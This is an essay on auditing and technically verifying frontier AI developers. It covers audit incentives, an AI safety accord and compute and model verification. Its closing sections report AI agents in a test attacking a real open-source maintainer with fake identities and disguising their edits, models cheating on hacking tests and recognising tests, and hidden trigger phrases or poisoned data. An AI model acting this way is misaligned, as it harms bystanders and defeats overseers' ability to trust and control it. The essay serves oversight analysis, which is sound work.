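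The threat of an audit can be enough to reduce corruption. In May 2009 the audit agency wrote to 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, report that the share of public purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The quality of health services didn't change, although patients often complained of absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Officials who rig a purchase can go to prison, while a clinic worker who doesn't turn up risks at most losing their job. A purchase also leaves documents at every step, whereas auditors can't easily settle a dispute between patients and staff about whether a clinic was open last month.

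In Brazil, audits helped to remove corrupt politicians, but Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found that the only short-run improvement among bureaucrats was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt towns. The effects of monitoring can also fade. Zamboni and Litschig describe research from Puerto Rico in which audits just before an election cut corruption by about 67%, but later audits found no lasting difference. They also describe an Indian scheme for monitoring nurses' attendance that worked at first but was useless within eighteen months because its own administrators undermined it.

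### From a finding to a consequence

An audit changes behaviour only if the auditor is willing to look for problems, able to prove them, and free to report them, and if whoever receives the report can and will act on it. If each of these four conditions holds 80% of the time, and they are independent, only 41% of problems will lead to any consequence. The studies suggest five questions for finding the condition most likely to fail.

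| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random | The federal audit agency |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | The federal government |
| Who re-checks the work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | Supervisors |
| Who reads the report? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | Prosecutors, a court, local legislators and the public |
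| What follows from a bad report? | Usually nothing, because the regulator didn't trust the reports | Possible closure, for the worst polluters | Prosecution or lost votes |

Who chooses the auditor matters even more in AI than it did in Gujarat, because AI auditors have so few customers. Suppose an auditor works for three frontier developers and each pays it $10 million a year. One unwelcome report could cost it a third of its income. If the auditor were paid from a common fund and someone other than the developers assigned the work, a developer could not punish the auditor by leaving. Assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful, though, since it takes time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work like this.

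Re-checking doesn't have to be frequent. If a second team repeats a random 20% of visits, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has only an 11% chance that none of them is repeated. For AI, the second team could rerun some of the tests on the same version of a model. The developer would have to keep that version unchanged, and the second team would need its own access to it.

Brazil's audit reports reached voters, who could remove a mayor. The public can't vote out a chief executive, so an AI audit report has to reach others with power over the company, such as regulators, directors, insurers or large customers. If the report goes only to managers who already know about the problem, they can ignore it.

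### A plan for auditing frontier developers

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, developers now tend to negotiate each outside assessment privately and to have influence over its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. The paper argues for examining the whole company: its security, the models it uses only internally, and how its managers make decisions about safety. An auditor who looked only at a model might pass it without noticing that the company protects its weights badly.

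Some audits are more thorough than others, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on the result. Level 1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess risks across the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, and the paper calls for research and trials to make such audits possible.

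The higher levels require a great deal of access. Auditors might see how a developer trains its models and allocates its computing power, study the models' internal workings, read governance records and interview staff. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the rest by computer.

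The plan is strongest on re-checking. It calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since a 2002 reform. It is weaker on auditors' financial incentives. It would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. But it only calls for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The 2002 reform also left companies hiring their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies rotate auditors, according to Duflo and colleagues, but the proposal didn't pass.

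The plan relies mainly on customers and insurers to impose consequences. Governments would require audits from developers that sell to them, especially in health and defence, and insurers would need to state whether they cover AI risks. This could restrain a developer that depends on government contracts, but it would do less to restrain one that sells mainly to consumers or uses its most dangerous model only for its own research.

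Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to be cautious about their support for audits. There is much less reason to doubt their account of how little access outsiders get, since many of them have had to negotiate for that access.

### Competing private regulators

Dean Ball, one of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has proposed giving developers a bigger reward for accepting scrutiny. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that take more than ordinary care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models. They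 would still have to obey consumer protection and civil rights laws.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he also sees political reasons to avoid one. Several private bodies could try different standards and methods, so a mistake by one wouldn't affect the whole industry. They could also pass safety research between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly. He would assess companies instead of individual models, as *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes. Rules that apply only above a technical threshold go out of date quickly. He notes that many existing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which improved through extra training after the main training run.

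The scheme's main risk is that developers would choose their own certifier, as factories chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in claims over misuse. A strict certifier would require $30 million of extra safety work, and a lenient one $5 million. Either certificate would remove the claims, so the developer would gain $10 million from the strict certifier and $35 million from the lenient one. Certifiers would therefore have an incentive to be lenient to attract customers.

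Ball anticipates the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the certifiers. Gujarat's regulator could also cancel an auditor's licence, but that power did little good while nobody was checking the auditors' figures. Random re-checks of certified companies would therefore be essential. If the re-checks failed, the public could be worse off than without the scheme, having given up a kind of lawsuit for a worthless certificate. If they worked, losing a certificate would cost this developer $40 million a year, a much clearer penalty than *Frontier AI Auditing* offers.

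### The White House accord

The American government has begun with something looser than either plan. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023. The companies committed to monitor safety internally, hire outside auditors, adopt technical controls and have their boards review the results. In *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg calls the accord a start and says it aims to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended.

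The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they may see and publish, and when they must finish |
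| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Which dangers the controls must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments | What happens if the committee finds a breach, or never meets |

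A promise is easier to check when it has a date. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, so by the summit anyone could count the ones that hadn't. By the new year it should be clear whether all six have hired an auditor, though that alone will be a weak signal. The contracts will matter more, especially whether they let the auditor choose what to examine and publish the findings without the company's approval.

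On the five questions, the accord so far resembles Gujarat's old system. Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit. None of the listed commitments provides for re-checks. The main reader is the company's own board, and boards vary widely in their independence. At Meta, a committee would ultimately answer to Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. The accord is also voluntary, and Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers have stayed out of it. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly three in ten factories filed no report, and the most polluting factories seem to have been among the most likely not to file.

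Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. It might still face an indirect one, since the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public statement about an audit as deceptive, and a listed company that misled its investors could be sued. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

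The task force started work in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Without written penalties, officials would have to rely on other powers, such as withdrawing contracts or opening investigations, which they could use against some companies and not others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, is one of the vice chairs. Anthropic therefore has reason to wonder whether the task force would treat its audit like a competitor's. Published penalties that applied equally to all six companies would protect them as well as the public.

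Clayton may also let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Its members would know the technology better than most officials, but they would also be setting the rules for their own audits. The organisation might fix the worst problem with the current arrangement if it could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. If it only wrote standards, each company could still choose a lenient auditor.

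None of this applies to the government's own use of AI, although Brazil's experience suggests audits of public bodies can work. A similar lottery could pick a few federal agencies each year and send auditors to check how they use AI, with security clearances where necessary. Brazil's auditors win their jobs in a competitive examination, earn good salaries and work in teams under a supervisor, which makes them harder to bribe. They also work for the federal government and audit the towns below it. No higher level of government can audit an American president, so auditors of the executive branch would need to report to Congress, as inspectors general do, and have better protection from dismissal.

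### False assurance

Critics of audits worry that a clean report will make people trust a company that doesn't deserve it. Gujarat's old system shows how badly this can go, and the problem isn't limited to small firms in a cheap market. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

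An empty audit can be worse than none if it makes a regulator or an insurer less careful. However, the experiment that exposed the false reports also removed most of them, so this objection applies mainly to audits in which the company picks the auditor and nobody checks the work. Stating the level of assurance would also help, because readers could see, for instance, that the auditor had taken the company's word about its security. Without audits, people usually have to rely on what a developer says about itself, which can be just as falsely reassuring.

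### Immature standards

Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and an instrument to measure against it, but there is no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be, and experts disagree about how to test for deception. The accord makes this worse by having companies hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose an easy one and pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes the danger of box-ticking and recommends that auditors choose their own measures rather than just confirm the ones a company prefers.

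Audits in Brazil worked on purchasing, where documents could prove wrongdoing, but not on clinics, where it was one person's word against another's. Avis and colleagues similarly found that audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement. AI auditors could therefore start with questions they can answer from records: whether the developer ran the tests it promised, how many employees can copy the model's weights, whether managers told the board about an incident, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. These checks don't require agreement on how to measure deception. They would have caught a company that promised two months of testing and stopped after two weeks, but not one that ran every promised test and still misjudged a dangerous model.

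### Secrets

Giving auditors deep access creates risks. A thief could steal a developer's methods from an auditor's laptop, and a former auditor might go to work for a rival. Governments also worry about foreign spies. *Frontier AI Auditing* answers that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. It suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse the material and give the auditors only a summary, though they would then have to trust the system, and perhaps the company that built it.

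These methods protect companies' secrets from auditors, but they do less to stop companies from claiming that too much is secret. When METR reviewed Anthropic's research speed-up, for instance, Anthropic redacted the evidence. A developer with something to hide would also claim secrecy, so someone else should decide what to remove. An accrediting body or a regulator with cleared staff could do this. Failing that, the auditor could at least say publicly whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions.

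## What technical inspection can verify

An auditor who reads a developer's records has to trust whoever kept them. Measuring the chips and models directly reduces the need for that trust, but only for some of the things the public wants to know.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author, Miles Brundage, later led *Frontier AI Auditing*, asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for outsiders to check against evidence. For example, outsiders could check "We ran this test on the model we now sell, and it scored 12%", but not "We take safety seriously". The paper calls developers trustworthy if they routinely give enough evidence for their claims. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because a developer could prove everything it said without mentioning its most dangerous model. The paper accepts that verifiable claims are only part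 of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly.

An inspector can count chips, identify the model running on them and record a test score, but no instrument can measure whether a chief executive would halt a profitable release, or whether a minister wants a surveillance system for catching terrorists or for watching opponents. Inspection can still influence their actions, because they have less reason to plan a breach that outsiders would detect.

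### Measuring computing power

Training a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from someone inside the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check one another, many of which would also work on companies. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, so they have reason to hope that verification is feasible. But they conclude that most of the methods need years of research before they can be used.

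An inspection could go like this:

1. Inspectors visit a data centre, count its AI chips and install cameras so that no chip can leave unnoticed.
2. The operator gives them a register showing how many chips each job used and for how long.
3. Inspectors choose some jobs at random and re-run parts of them in a second data centre that both sides trust. They learn whether the results match the register, but don't see the code or data.
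4. They add up the chip-hours they couldn't verify and work out whether these would be enough for a forbidden training run.

If 5% of the jobs in the register are false, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The fourth step is harder. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 90% of those hours, the remaining 7.2 million are far too few for a forbidden run, but after ten months at that rate the unverified hours would be enough for one.

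Inspectors could count chips and install cameras today if the owner let them in. Re-running jobs is only a proposal, because it needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets.

Another proposal would limit the connections between chips instead of inspecting the jobs they run. Chips that share a training run have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict the group's connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. They are less hopeful about inferring what chips are doing from their electricity use, since a government could disguise the pattern.

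They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared job. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by replying to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

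### Identifying the model and the test

A standard calculation can turn a model's weights into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so a developer can publish the fingerprint and keep the model secret.

An inspector also needs to know that the chips are running the model with that fingerprint. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a locked area of a chip that runs only code the developer and tester have both approved. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, and neither can see what the other loaded. The chip then releases only the score and the model's fingerprint, signed with its own key. If the system that serves customers later produces the same fingerprint, those customers are using the model that the tester examined.

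Nvidia's chips already offer a form of this locked area. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of the full procedure soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government. Without special hardware, an outsider can ask the tested model and the public one the same questions and compare the answers. This works now, but is more likely to expose a crude substitution than a subtle change.

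Their estimates suggest the following state of development:

| What the inspector wants to confirm | Method | State |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a data centre has | Visits, counting and cameras | Works now, with the owner's permission |
| Roughly where a chip is | Timed signals | Proposed |
| What jobs the chips did | Re-running samples in a trusted data centre | Proposed |
| That chips are not part of a large training run | Restricted connections | Proposed, using mostly existing technology |
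| Which model customers are using | A fingerprint from a locked area of the chip | Prototype |
| That an agreed test took place | Running the model and test together in the locked area | Prototype |

A matching fingerprint doesn't cover the instructions and filters that a developer puts around its model. The same weights can behave quite differently without them, so inspectors would need to record them too.

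A genuine test can also mislead people. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because someone else might get the model to succeed at a task it failed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting agents use more computing power during a test changed their measured ability. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low score from a test that used little computing power, unless the agreement specified how much to use. Scores can also be too high if models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

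### What one government could check about another

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, they could start by admitting each other's inspectors to declared data centres. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart think would work for verifying a wide range of claims. Interviews are one of the few methods that can reveal plans, but they may fail for secret military projects, where governments need them most, because employees could face prison for talking.

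Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The survey recommends tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them, instead of searching for hidden data centres. Tracking could still miss chips that smugglers have already moved. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

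A limit on computing power also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Both countries could then build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent, and inspectors could truthfully report that they had obeyed the limit.

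These inspections would not show either government how the other planned to use its models, especially on its own citizens. Those citizens might not even see the findings, because the governments could agree to keep them secret.

### Models with concealed loyalties

A fingerprint could prove that every ministry was using the same model, but it could not show whether someone had built a secret loyalty into the model to make it obey a particular person or faction in a crisis.

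Ordinary tests may miss a concealed loyalty because it might affect the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as a disputed election, or after a secret phrase. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10²⁰ possibilities, so a tester who tried a billion of them would have a one in 100 billion chance of finding it. The model might also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

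Someone other than the head of the company, such as a single employee or perhaps an outsider, might be able to poison a model's training data by planting material that changes the model's behaviour. Research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this may be easier than experts had believed.

Records of training would give investigators more to work with than tests alone. The most useful would be:

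- the source and fingerprint of every set of training data, and the name of anyone who changed it
- the instructions and scoring rules that shaped the model's behaviour in the later stages of training
- a saved copy of the model from the start and end of each stage
- a log of who could change the data, code or weights, and who approved each change

The model at the end of one training stage should have the same fingerprint as the model at the start of the next. If it doesn't, someone has changed it in between. Investigators could also repeat a suspicious stage from a saved copy to see whether the recorded data produce the recorded model. Counting chip-hours would probably not help, because changing a finished model's behaviour takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

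Records are useful only if staff make them as they work and store them where a plotter can't rewrite them. Even then, they may fail to expose planted material that looks innocent. But they would force a plotter to deceive or recruit more people, any of whom might talk.

An agreement could also require models to refuse certain orders, whoever gave them. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of work, developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added a secret exception.

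### Who tests for the government?

Two official bodies already do some of this work. One is AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers let it switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can see what a model is capable of. In one recent investigation, its researchers could also read models' full written reasoning. But they lacked information about how the developers had trained the models, which would be most useful in a search for concealed loyalties.

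AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. A company can therefore withdraw access, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nobody can withdraw access to an open model this way, but AISI found that two recent open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

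AISI has published results unfavorable to AI companies. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Companies don't hire AISI the way factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. AISI is less independent of ministers, who run the department it belongs to.

The American body is CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered,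 who could read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did stop them, American officials could end AISI's access to American models even when the companies wanted to continue.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the American centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. There they would report to presidential advisers Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have trouble telling if anyone had altered a finding, though these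 reports don't prove that anyone has.

### When a test reached real people

In July 2026 the British institute itself lost control of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by setting AI agents a hacking challenge. They ran it 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

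In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

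AISI admits it was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and staff hadn't reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. These errors don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly.

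The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected an agent using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute correctly says that it found the problem through its own procedures, but for three days the main protection was the caution of people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

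Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An inspector who asked a model about its loyalties could likewise get a correct answer that didn't predict what the model would do.

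Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's results are similarly hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

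These researchers work for the institute whose test went wrong, and they shared and discussed findings with Anthropic. The institute looks better if the model was mainly at fault, and Anthropic looks better if the test was, so readers need someone else to check both. The institute has arranged for METR to review the incident and is giving it the transcripts. But in August the institute and METR were still working out what the review would cover, so the institute had some say in that.

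The institute also paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, helped with the changes. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing.

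To its credit, the British institute disclosed its incident within weeks, but it largely decided what to disclose. Parliament could require official testers to report such incidents by a fixed deadline to a body outside their department, and to let that body choose the reviewer.
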